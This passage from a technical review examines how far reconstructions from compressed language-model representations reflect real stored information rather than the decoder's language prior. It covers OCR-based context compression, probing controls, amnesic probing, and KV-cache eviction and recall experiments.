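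| Compressor | Decoder | Reconstruction | Counterfactual facts (ConflictQA) | Exact relations (web pages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B | Llama, 8B | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3, 4B | Qwen3, 4B | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3, 32B | Llama, 8B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3, 32B | Qwen3, 4B | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3, 32B | Qwen3, 32B | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.55 |

The 32B compressor did worse than the 4B one with both of the decoders that were paired with each. It still did badly with a 32B decoder, so a decoder too weak for its compressor doesn't explain the result. The larger decoder presumably has more world knowledge, but it didn't overwrite more facts. Switching from the Qwen decoder to the Llama one raised the 4B compressor's scores by 13 and 19 points, which is about as large as the effect of changing the compressor.

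These comparisons don't show how the wrong fact gets into the text. The large compressor may write "honey bee" into its vectors because its own processing shifts an unusual phrase towards a common one, or it may write something vague that the decoder completes from its own knowledge. A decoder trained from scratch on passages with randomly assigned facts could distinguish these possibilities. It would not have learned that Einstein was born in Germany, so if it still produced "Germany" from a passage that said "France", the error must have come from the compressor.

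To look for the cause, the researchers stacked the vectors of many texts and computed their effective rank, the measure that Ye and colleagues applied to attention. It rose with size, from 857 for the smallest Qwen compressor to 1,169 for the largest. The researchers suggest that a large compressor spreads a text over more directions and so leaves familiar alternatives close by. The numbers don't fit this explanation well. Effective rank rose by a quarter between the 0.6B and 4B Qwen models, with no loss of accuracy, but by only 3 per cent between the 8B and 32B models, where accuracy on counterfactual facts fell by 14 points.

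They also tested the idea by removing the weakest directions from the 8B compressor's vectors. A mild cut raised accuracy on exact relations from 0.729 to 0.745, closing about a sixth of the gap to the 4B compressor's 0.823, but stronger cuts did serious damage. Excess directions are therefore at most a small part of the problem.

Their other measure is conditional entropy, the decoder's uncertainty about the next token when it sees the vectors and the correct earlier tokens:

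$$H_t(Z) = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},Z)\,\log p(v \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},Z)$$

Entropy is summed over the whole vocabulary and doesn't depend on the true token. Larger compressors left the decoder more uncertain than mid-sized ones, and higher uncertainty went with more semantic drift. This link is plausible because, in drift, several versions of a sentence remain possible. But entropy can't detect confident overwriting. If the decoder gives "Germany" a probability of 0.99 where the original text has "France", the entropy is close to zero although the NLL is high.

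Larger compressors also reached a lower training loss, which is surprising if they left the decoder less certain, because a well-calibrated decoder's average entropy equals its average NLL. The training loss covered both reconstruction and prediction of the following segment, so the larger compressors may have improved mainly on prediction, for which the gist of the text is enough.

Some of the decline may come from the training setup. The researchers used the same learning rate for every compressor, although very large models usually need a lower one. They varied the balance of the two losses only for the 0.6B and 4B models. The 11B and 90B Llama models are also vision models with the image encoder removed, so the sharp drop after 3B coincides with a change in the kind of model. The Qwen models have no such change, but their accuracy still fell at 32B.

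The scoring exaggerates the differences between compressors. To make the test harder, the researchers dropped every counterfactual question that all five Qwen compressors answered correctly at ratio 16. Suppose one compressor gets 95 per cent of 2,000 questions right and another gets 85 per cent. If the filter removes 1,000 questions that both got right, the scores become 90 and 70 per cent, and the gap doubles.

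The mismatch at ratio 4 is harder to explain. The 90B compressor reached a BLEU of 0.97 on web pages, which corresponds to two or three scattered wrong words in 200. Yet it got only 59 per cent of the exact-relation questions about web pages right, and so few wrong words would not normally make about 40 per cent of the answers wrong. The passages kept for the questions were harder than average, and the paper gives no BLEU score for them alone. It also gives no score for the same questions with the original text, so the model that answers them may have caused some of the errors.

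Tests on two document collections include that comparison. The decoder turned the compressed documents back into text, and a model then answered questions from it. On MuSiQue, whose questions combine facts from several passages, the F1 score was 33.3 with the original documents and 9.1 with none. At a compression ratio of 4, it was 24.1 with the 0.6B compressor and 14.6 with the 32B one, so the larger compressor produced less useful text here. The 32B compressor's exact-match score of 0.5 per cent is harder to believe, since the model scored 2.7 per cent with no documents. A change in the form of the answers may have contributed to the low score.

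### Text stored as pictures

The language prior is also central to a dispute over optical compression, which stores text as an image. In *DeepSeek-OCR* (2025), Wei, Sun and Li used a vision encoder to turn each page image into a small number of image tokens, from which a language model wrote out the text. They proposed this form of optical character recognition (OCR) as a way to shorten a language model's context, with the image tokens as the compressed representation.

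They tested it on 100 English pages from a benchmark called Fox:

| Text tokens on the page | Pages | Ratio with 64 image tokens | Precision | Ratio with 100 image tokens | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600–700 | 7 | 10.5 | 96.5% | 6.7 | 98.5% |
| 700–800 | 28 | 11.8 | 93.8% | 7.5 | 97.3% |
| 800–900 | 28 | 13.2 | 83.8% | 8.5 | 96.8% |
| 900–1,000 | 14 | 15.1 | 85.9% | 9.7 | 96.8% |
| 1,000–1,100 | 11 | 16.5 | 79.3% | 10.6 | 91.5% |
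| 1,100–1,200 | 8 | 17.7 | 76.4% | 11.3 | 89.8% |
| 1,200–1,300 | 4 | 19.7 | 59.1% | 12.6 | 87.1% |

Precision was about 97 per cent at compression ratios below 10 and about 60 per cent near 20, though the second figure comes from only four pages. Wei and colleagues suggest that precision falls because longer pages have more complicated layouts and their letters blur when the image shrinks. They acknowledge that OCR results alone are not enough to validate optical compression of a model's context.

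In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (January 2026), Liang, Ying and colleagues tested how much of this precision depends on the text being ordinary English. They rendered the Fox pages as plain images and altered the words. In one version, they replaced key words with absurd but similar-looking ones, such as "breadflutter" for "butterfly". In another, they shuffled the letters within 10 per cent of the words. A third consisted entirely of random strings of two to ten letters.

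| Text on the page | 64 image tokens | 100 image tokens | 256 image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.0% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| Absurd replacements | 76.8% | 91.6% | 97.3% |
| Letters shuffled in 10% of words | 76.7% | 86.6% | 94.0% |
| Random letters throughout | 19.8% | 42.1% | 61.7% |

The model's errors reflect its prior, such as when it read "Squeaker" as "Square" and turned "ayreadl" back into "already". Liang and colleagues conclude that most of the precision in the compressed modes comes from "linguistic hallucination, not visual recognition".

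That claim is too strong, because random text is harder to store as well as harder to guess. A random string of six letters, each upper or lower case, takes about 34 bits to specify, while six letters of ordinary prose take far fewer. In *Optical Context Compression Is Just (Bad) Autoencoding* (2025), Lee, Yang and Berg-Kirkpatrick trained DeepSeek-OCR's decoder to continue Wikipedia articles. Given the preceding text, it reached a perplexity of 4.8, or about 3 bits per word.

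If we treat the 19.8 per cent as a share of words, recovering that many random strings takes about 7 bits per word on the page, or nearly 3 if the model recovered only the shortest strings. The image tokens for random text therefore delivered about as much information as prose requires, or more. Similarly, Kuratov and colleagues' fitted vectors held half as many random words as words of prose, but about the same number of bits.

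A precision score also counts a word as wrong even if some of its letters are right. The model read "pWxZCks" as "piwZckus", which would be very hard to produce without seeing the word. With 64 image tokens, a page of 1,000 text tokens has to fit into 512 by 512 pixels, or roughly 60 pixels per character including the space around it. At that size, a person would also need context to tell some letters apart.

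The milder changes are more informative about ordinary use. With 64 image tokens, shuffling a tenth of the words lowered precision by 11 points, roughly the drop expected if the decoder got nearly all the shuffled words wrong and the rest of the page was little affected. With 256 image tokens, precision fell by only four points. When the representation is small, the decoder may get an unusual word wrong even if it reconstructs the surrounding text well, as with the altered facts in the compressor study.

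Other OCR systems also did worse on random letters, but the drops varied widely. A general vision-language model with seven billion parameters fell from 98.1 to 46.9 per cent, and the larger MonkeyOCR model fell from 97.4 to 80.0. PaddleOCR, a traditional system that recognises characters in a separate step, fell only from 94.4 to 89.5.

Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, found the same contrast in Ancient Greek and Arabic. Changing the word order raised the character error rate of five vision-language models by at most 1.7 percentage points. Rearranging characters raised it by 11 to 42 points, and raised the rate of two traditional systems by 3 to 6. The models seem to rely more on familiar spelling than on whether a sentence makes sense, though the researchers note that the models may just be more sensitive to unfamiliar strings of characters.

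Two further tests by Liang and colleagues reveal more about the decoder than about the image tokens. In the first, DeepSeek-OCR's decoder could hardly answer four-choice questions about a page in any form. It scored 27.7 per cent when given the plain text and about 20 per cent when given the image tokens, and Liang and colleagues took the lower score as a sign that optical compression destroys meaning. In the second, precision fell to zero at page lengths between 8,500 and 10,500 tokens. The decoder's training length is a likelier cause than the limited capacity of the image grid, which was their explanation, because the limit was about the same in modes with 64 and 400 image tokens and Wei and colleagues had trained the model on sequences of 8,192 tokens.

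### The same task without the picture

Even if image tokens carry real information about the text, it is still unclear whether encoding the text as an image helps. Lee and colleagues compared DeepSeek-OCR's vision encoder with encoders that worked directly on the token embeddings. They paired each encoder with DeepSeek-OCR's decoder and trained each system to reproduce the first 1,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles. A decoder that is certain of every correct token has a perplexity of 1.

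| Encoder | Compression ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Vision, released model without further training | 12.8 | 1.77 |
| Vision, after further training | 12.8 | 1.14 |
| Averages of neighbouring embeddings | 9.8 | 1.16 |
| Small convolutional network on embeddings | 15.4 | 1.01 |

The convolutional network, which merges neighbouring embeddings step by step, outperformed the vision encoder at a higher compression ratio and with about an eighth as many parameters. Simple averaging came close at moderate ratios. Lee and colleagues argue that turning text into a picture is an unnecessary step, since it discards embeddings that already represent the words and makes the encoder recover the words from pixels.

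By their numbers, the decoder would have a perplexity of at least about 4.8 on such text without the image, judging by its predictions with long preceding passages in view. With the image, the released model's perplexity is 1.77. The image tokens therefore reduced the NLL from about 1.57 to 0.57 nats per token, supplying nearly two-thirds of what the decoder could not predict. This estimate is rough because the 4.8 comes from later parts of the articles and from a decoder with further training, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that the decoder mostly guesses.

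In *Context Cascade Compression*, Liu and Qiu (2025) used one language model to compress text and a larger one to rebuild it. On Fox pages of 1,200 to 1,300 tokens, they reported 98.4 per cent precision with 64 vectors, compared with 59.1 per cent for DeepSeek-OCR with 64 image tokens. With 32 vectors, a compression ratio of nearly 40, precision was still 93.3 per cent. Their decoder activates about five times as many parameters per token as DeepSeek-OCR's, so it may also have a stronger prior. The system rebuilt passages with scrambled word order almost perfectly, but they showed this only for examples of about 200 tokens at a ratio of 6, not at the high ratios.

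Later papers on optical compression report practical drawbacks. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Tokens* reports severe accuracy losses on questions about text stored as images, and large differences between models. According to *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?* (2026), models also produce longer chains of reasoning when they read text as images, which offsets some of the saving from compression.

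### Random labels as a control

Grammar probes raise a similar difficulty, since a powerful probe may learn which tag usually goes with which word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed training the same probe on a task unrelated to grammar, in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them.

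They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. Suppose a large probe gets 97 per cent of real tags right and 92 per cent of random labels, while a small one gets 96 and 71. The large probe is slightly more accurate, but its selectivity is 5 points, compared with 25 for the small one, so the small probe's success is better evidence about the states. In their experiments, linear probes were more selective than multilayer ones at similar accuracy. Probes on a trained ELMo layer and on a random representation also had similar accuracy on parts of speech, but selectivity was much higher for the trained layer.

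Accuracy on the control task depends on the model's states as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probe was applied to a model with random weights. The probe can only give a word its memorised label if the states identify the word. Pimentel and colleagues also objected that the control task is unlike the task it is supposed to control for. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation.

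A newer variant keeps more of the real task's structure. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's states whether it would succeed at a task. Success was more common from some positions than from others, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. Shuffling the labels among states at the same position kept each position's success rate but removed the link between a particular state and its outcome. All 50 of the main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

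Random labels can't be carried over directly to reconstruction. A probe learns them from its training data, and this helps on the test set because the same words appear there too. A text decoder's advantage comes from its prior, which consists of regularities that also hold in texts it has never seen.

A decoder that does well on random text is reassuring because it can't have predicted the words from its own knowledge of likely text, whereas a probe that does well on random labels is suspect because it can learn almost anything. But random text only stops the decoder from using that knowledge. To measure how much the knowledge contributes on ordinary text, one has to run the decoder without the vectors.

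### Measuring the prior directly

The most direct control is to train the decoder with a constant in place of the vectors, a text-only control that Ye and colleagues' experiment lacks. Blanking out the vectors after the decoder has learned to use them isn't enough, because that decoder wasn't trained on blank input and may do worse than one trained without the vectors. This would make the vectors look more important than they are.

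Vectors from another text can serve the same purpose if the decoder trains on the mismatched pairs, since it then learns to ignore the vectors. Zhao and colleagues' control for Rep2Text worked this way. If the vectors are swapped only at test time, a decoder that uses them will start to reproduce the other text, so its score shows how strongly it relies on the vectors, not how much it could guess without them.

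The result also depends on which other text is used. If a delivery record is paired with a vector from a novel, the real vector's measured advantage includes the information that the text is a delivery record. A vector from a different delivery record already gives the decoder the usual layout and phrases, so the advantage comes only from the particular names and numbers. This second pairing corresponds to shuffling labels within a position.

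Altered text is a more targeted test than random text because most of the passage stays the same. A researcher can change "red strawberry" to "white strawberry", compress both versions, and score only the changed word. The decoder then can't raise its score by guessing ordinary phrasing, and the vectors don't have to hold a page of meaningless letters. The new word should be possible but unlikely, because if it is too strange, the test measures how well the compressor handles unfamiliar input, as random text does.

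In an unaltered text, we can score only the tokens that a decoder without vectors gets wrong. Suppose that decoder gets 42 of 100 tokens right, and a decoder with vectors gets 60 right, including 22 of the 58 that the first decoder missed. The second decoder's accuracy on those 58 tokens is 38 per cent. The overall gain of 18 tokens understates how much the vectors contributed if they also misled the second decoder on the 4 tokens that only the first got right. A fresh decoder without vectors would also get some of the 58 right by chance, so its score on them gives the baseline.

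Comparing each true token's log-probability with and without the vectors also captures smaller changes and shows which words the vectors helped the decoder predict. Names and numbers are worth averaging separately, because common words can otherwise hide a failure on these few important tokens.

Karamolegkou and colleagues made this kind of token-by-token comparison for the words their OCR models produced, running each model with and without the image. In Greek, olmOCR's fluent but wrong words depended less on the image than its confused letters did, as one would expect if the model guessed the words from its prior and misread the letters. The eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model showed the opposite pattern, with wrong words depending more on the image. A plausible wrong word can therefore come from either guessing or misreading the page, and the cause can't be determined from the word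 alone.

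## Content that can be decoded but is not used

A good reconstruction shows that a probing decoder can recover a text from the vectors, but the model that reads those vectors may not use the information in them. For instance, Badger's new decoder did not use the information-rich vectors of a frozen autoencoder until he trained it to. To test whether a model uses information, researchers remove or change something inside the model and measure the effect on its output.

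### Removing a property

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses the grammatical information that can be decoded from its states. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's final states. They then removed the directions that the classifier relied on, trained a new classifier on the altered states, and repeated this until a classifier did little better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they passed the altered states to BERT's output layer and counted how often it still produced the right word. Because removing any directions might reduce that number, they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

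Before any removal, BERT got 94 per cent of the words right. (The words were visible in its input.)

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
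| Dependency labels | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for guessing, yet BERT did slightly better when researchers removed this information. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with how much removing the property hurt BERT, though six is too few to establish much. The phrase result applies only to the last layer. When the researchers hid the words and removed the property from BERT's middle layers instead, accuracy fell a little, so the model may use phrase boundaries early and no longer need them at the end.

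*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) studies small transformers that had to close nested brackets in the right order, a task whose required computation is known exactly. Probes could read the nesting depth from the model's states, but removing this information had almost no effect. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its matching opener lowered accuracy by 97 points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by one. Interventions on the queries and keys showed that the depth information did help direct that attention, so a property that seems unused at one point in a network can be used at another.

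### Retention, accessibility and utilisation

A system can shrink a KV cache without gist tokens by evicting entries, which means deleting the keys and values of some tokens and leaving the rest unchanged. *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics* (Ananthanarayanan, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2026) distinguishes three properties of information in such a cache. Retention means that the cache still stores the information, accessibility means that attention still has a path to it, and utilisation means that the model uses it when answering.

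Each attention head can evict different tokens, so direct access to a token ends only when every head has dropped it. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues measure how often this happens to the tokens that contain the answer, T_ans, at a compression level α:

$$\text{GER}(\alpha) = \frac{1}{|T_{\text{ans}}|}\sum_{t \in T_{\text{ans}}} \mathbb{1}[\text{no head keeps } t]$$

If eight heads each keep a given token independently with probability p, at least one keeps it with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸. This is 99.6 per cent if the heads keep half their entries, but only 57 per cent if they keep a tenth. In tests on five Llama and Qwen models, invented answers became much more common at about 90 per cent eviction, and their rate rose with this ratio. Some answers were wrong even though the relevant tokens had survived. The researchers suggest that too many heads were attending to the same token and could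 not shift to the evidence.

Their other evidence that retention isn't enough is weaker. Linear probes on the model's states still worked when its answers had started to fail, but they predicted only the category of the answer, such as a person or a place. A cache can lose a person's name and still contain the information that the answer is a person. The category may even have come from the question. Each passage came with several questions, so a probe could predict the right category for each only if the states reflected the question.

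Ananthanarayanan and colleagues also argue that once every head has evicted the answer, the model must rely on its general knowledge. This assumes that no surviving entry has already absorbed the answer, but the experiments on relayed content described below show that one can.

### Image patches that a decoder can rebuild

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel Decodability Is Not a Compression Signal*, applied these distinctions to images and measured use by direct intervention. They studied two models that answer questions about pictures and store keys and values for about 250 visual tokens per picture. Gemma-4-12B takes in pixels directly, while InternVL3.5-8B first runs them through a vision encoder. The questions were about text in photographs, so the answer usually lay in one small area. They divided each photograph into a four-by-four grid and scored each patch for decodability,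 use and attention.

The researchers measured decodability by training a small convolutional network to rebuild the picture from the first layer's keys and values, which the model computes before it sees a question. The network projects each token's 4,096 numbers to a small cell on a grid, then enlarges each cell to 16 by 16 pixels. A patch scores well if its rebuilt edges line up with those in the original. The researchers then subtracted the patch's score after shuffling the tokens' positions, which leaves only what the decoder learned from the right tokens.

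To measure use, they blocked attention to one patch u at a time and recorded how much less likely the correct answer became:

$$\Delta(u) = \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{full cache}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{cache without } u)$$

If the probability drops from 0.5 to 0.25, Δ is 0.69. When a patch that contained the answer was compared with one that didn't, the patch with the answer had the higher Δ 79 per cent of the time in Gemma and 77 per cent in InternVL.

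A simple correlation between how easily a patch can be rebuilt and how useful it is could mislead. For example, if photographers tend to put signs in the middle of the frame and also focus there, central patches would be both easier to rebuild and more useful, even if the model had no preference for content that a decoder can rebuild. The researchers therefore ranked the patches within each picture, removed from both rankings whatever texture, position and attention could predict, and correlated what was left. They used 48 pictures to set the expected direction of the correlation and ran the test on 72 others.

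| Correlation within pictures | Gemma | InternVL |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability and use | −0.01 (−0.08 to 0.06) | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.01) |
| Attention and use | 0.11 (0.04 to 0.18) | 0.12 (0.05 to 0.18) |
| Decodability and attention | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.02) |

The brackets show 95 per cent intervals. Attention here means the weight that the question's tokens put on a patch. It explains only about 1 per cent of the variation in use, but that is enough to show that the method can detect a link where one exists.

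Noise in the measure of use lowers all of these correlations. The two models' use scores correlated at only 0.12 on the same pictures and questions. If both models relied on the same patches and their scores differed only through noise, a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of √0.12, or about 0.35. On that assumption, the upper limits for decodability correspond to true correlations of about 0.17 in Gemma and 0.03 in InternVL, which are still small.

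The decoder is a more serious limitation. Zhou and colleagues trained it on 200 pictures, and its average score was only about 0.11 in Gemma and less than half that in InternVL. A perfect match of edges would score close to 1. The score also measures how well edges match rather than whether letters are legible, although the questions were about reading. Patches containing the answer were harder to rebuild than others, perhaps because the decoder blurs small print. A stronger decoder, or one that had to output the words, might rank the patches differently.

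Some compression methods choose which entries to evict according to how well they can be reconstructed, so Zhou and colleagues also tested decodability as an eviction rule. They removed 4, 8 or 12 of the 16 patches and measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer fell.

| Patches removed | Gemma: 4 | 8 | 12 | InternVL: 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least attention | 0.25 | 0.68 | 2.84 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 2.49 |
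| Most decodable | 0.77 | 2.40 | 4.56 | 0.63 | 2.33 | 5.46 |
| Most decodable, after adjustment | 1.16 | 3.20 | 5.49 | 1.54 | 2.95 | 5.35 |
| Random | 1.46 | 3.04 | 5.17 | 1.79 | 3.53 | 6.35 |

Evicting the most decodable patches, on the assumption that they are redundant, did better than random choice when four patches were removed. After adjustment for texture, position and attention, the rule did not differ reliably from chance at any of the three levels. The opposite rule, which keeps the most decodable patches because they might be valuable, was no better than chance for Gemma and worse than chance for InternVL, judging by the sum of the single-patch effects.

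When the researchers evicted single tokens instead of whole patches, the adjusted score weakly predicted which tokens the model could do without. Removing the most decodable half or three-quarters of the tokens was safer than removing random ones. Attention was a better predictor at every level of removal. These results apply to rebuilding pixels. Methods that reconstruct a model's internal features use a different signal, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some of them work well.

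"Use" in this study also means use in answering one question. A shop's phone number doesn't help answer a question about the shop's name, but it must still be kept in a cache that has to serve later questions.

### A number planted in a chain of reasoning

A planted fact gives a cleaner test of use, because the researcher knows where it entered the text and the model cannot guess it. *AbridgeKV* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used one to test a model that compresses its own reasoning as it writes. After each block of 512 tokens, the model runs a set of gist tokens, called pause tokens in the paper, over the block. It keeps an average of 128 of the gist tokens' cache entries per layer and discards the block's entries. It learns to do this from next-token prediction alone. On 446 competition mathematics problems, it scored 43.0 per cent, compared with 43.8 per cent for the same base model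 trained on the same data with a full cache.

The researchers took the model's own solutions and inserted a sentence that defined a random four-digit value, such as "Denote this intermediate result as Q₇ = 7391". They asked for the value after one, two, four and eight compressions, so the 93 edited solutions gave 372 cases. The model succeeded if its most likely next tokens were the four digits, which would happen by chance about once in 10,000 attempts.

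The model with the compressed cache recalled the planted value in 73 per cent of cases, compared with 98 per cent for the full-cache model. Compression therefore made the model lose about a quarter of the planted values, even though it hardly affected the score on the problems. Recall did not decline between one and eight compressions, so the loss must occur when the model first compresses the block or when it reads the result.

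Two further findings show that the model recalled the value through the gist entries of the block that held it. Removing those entries reduced recall to zero, so the model had no other copy that it could use. The tokens that produced the digits also attended to those entries far more than to any other block's, and far more than the same tokens did when no value had been planted.

Attention was just as strong when recall failed. Cai and colleagues conclude that the model finds the right entries but that they hold too little information. However, attention weights only show where a model reads, so the digits might be present in a form that the model cannot decode. Training a probing decoder on the entries and testing it on the failed cases could help decide between these explanations.

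The researchers also tested numbers that the model had written itself. When the model reused a number from the previous block, it gave the later digits a probability of 0.99. This fell to about 0.69 when the researchers replaced that block's gist entries with another block's. The model could still work out that much from the rest of the solution, so a planted random value is the stricter test. Replacing the entries only in the 12 layers with the smallest share of the cache made no difference, so the content the model used was in the other 24.

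### Content that has moved

A model can also recover a fact after the fact's own cache entries are gone. In *Thinking Outside the Box*, DeLise and Cromelin (2026) tested five models with a cache that held only the latest 512 tokens. Each prompt stated a secret code, continued with filler and ended by asking for the code. The model chose among four answers, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

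The information can survive because later tokens attend to the code while it is still in the cache and can store information about it in their own keys and values, which tokens after them can attend to. With a window of W tokens, each layer can move information at most W − 1 positions, so a model with L layers can in principle use information from up to L(W − 1) positions back. For 32 layers and a window of 512, that is 16,352 positions.

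Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta, was right 100 per cent of the time at the first position where it could no longer attend to the code. Mistral 7B scored 97 per cent, Llama 3.1 8B scored 82 per cent, and two small Qwen models scored 47 and 32 per cent. Accuracy was close to chance when the researchers discarded the cache and recomputed it from the last 512 tokens of text.

These scores are less impressive than they look because the code had only just left the cache. Most of the question's tokens could still attend to it, so the model could have retrieved the answer in advance. A later experiment avoids this problem by evicting the code at least 32 tokens before the end, before the short question begins. When the instruction that identified the code came less than one window before it, Glimmer still averaged 95 per cent and Mistral 54. When the gap was 512 tokens or more,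 they averaged 63 and 40 per cent, and the other three models were near chance. Glimmer and Mistral were both designed with sliding-window attention, which may have trained them to pass information along, but the models also differ in many other ways.

A probe applied only to the code's own position would find nothing, and the code would wrongly be counted as lost. Deng and colleagues probed one gist token at a time, so they could also have missed copies that had moved to other tokens.

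*MEMENTO* (2026) used probes to trace such copies. Its models write a short text summary of each block of reasoning, then delete the block from the cache. They keep the summary's keys and values, which they computed while the block was visible. The researchers planted a random five-digit passcode in a block and trained probes to read its digits from the summaries' cache entries. With an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probes got 65 per cent of digits right from that block's own summary, although its text had nothing to do with the passcode. They got 27 per cent right from the next summary, which the model wrote after deleting the block, and 10 per cent, which is chance, from the summary before the block.

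The trace in the next summary may be a by-product that the model never uses. In a small transformer that the researchers trained for comparison, a similar trace stayed about equally strong while accuracy on the task rose from 77 to 95 per cent. To test whether the model uses the trace, the researchers kept the text of the summaries but recomputed their cache entries without the deleted blocks. Accuracy on a set of competition problems fell from 66.1 to 50.8 per cent, so the model does seem to need something in those entries beyond the words. But the test removed what each summary had taken directly from its own block as well as anything relayed from earlier blocks, and it gave the model a kind of cache that was absent from its training.

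### When removal misleads

Removing content can cause other damage, such as leaving the model with an unfamiliar cache. In the amnesic probing experiments, erasing dependency labels removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions, so little other information could survive. Elazar and colleagues checked for such damage by giving the model the correct labels back and briefly retraining its output layer. Word accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but reached only 74 per cent for dependency labels, so removing the dependency labels must have destroyed other content as well.

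Replacement does less damage than removal, because the model still receives the usual amount of plausible input. Cai and colleagues got about the same result whether they removed a block's gist entries or replaced them with another block's, so having fewer entries did not cause the problem. There is no such comparison for blocking attention to fitted vectors, described in an earlier section.

Replacement can also show whether the new content steers the answer or only disturbs it. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) studied models that process a row of meaningless dots before they answer. The researchers ran a model on two problems with the same arithmetic but a different hidden value, then copied the cached states of the dots from one run to the other. The answer changed in 34.7 per cent of 409 pairs, but it became the other problem's answer in only 6.4 per cent. A removal test would have shown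 only that the answer changed. But the other problem's answer also rose hundreds of places in the model's ranking, which disturbance alone would not explain.

Redundant copies cause the opposite error. If two patches of a photograph both show the answer, removing either one may change nothing, so both will look unused. Zhou and colleagues' figures suggest this happened. Removing four random patches from Gemma's cache lowered the log-probability of the answer by 1.46, removing twelve lowered it by 5.17, and removing all sixteen lowered it by 8.1. Removing the last four therefore lowered it about twice as much as removing the first four. InternVL shows the same pattern. The patches must be partly redundant, so tests on single patches understate how much the model uses each one. Testing every combination would avoid this, but 16 patches have 65,536 combinations for each question.

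A model can also restore information that a researcher has removed. After Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the layers above it lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Their method erases only what a linear classifier can find, so later layers may have recovered the information from a form that such a classifier misses, or worked it out again from the neighbouring words.
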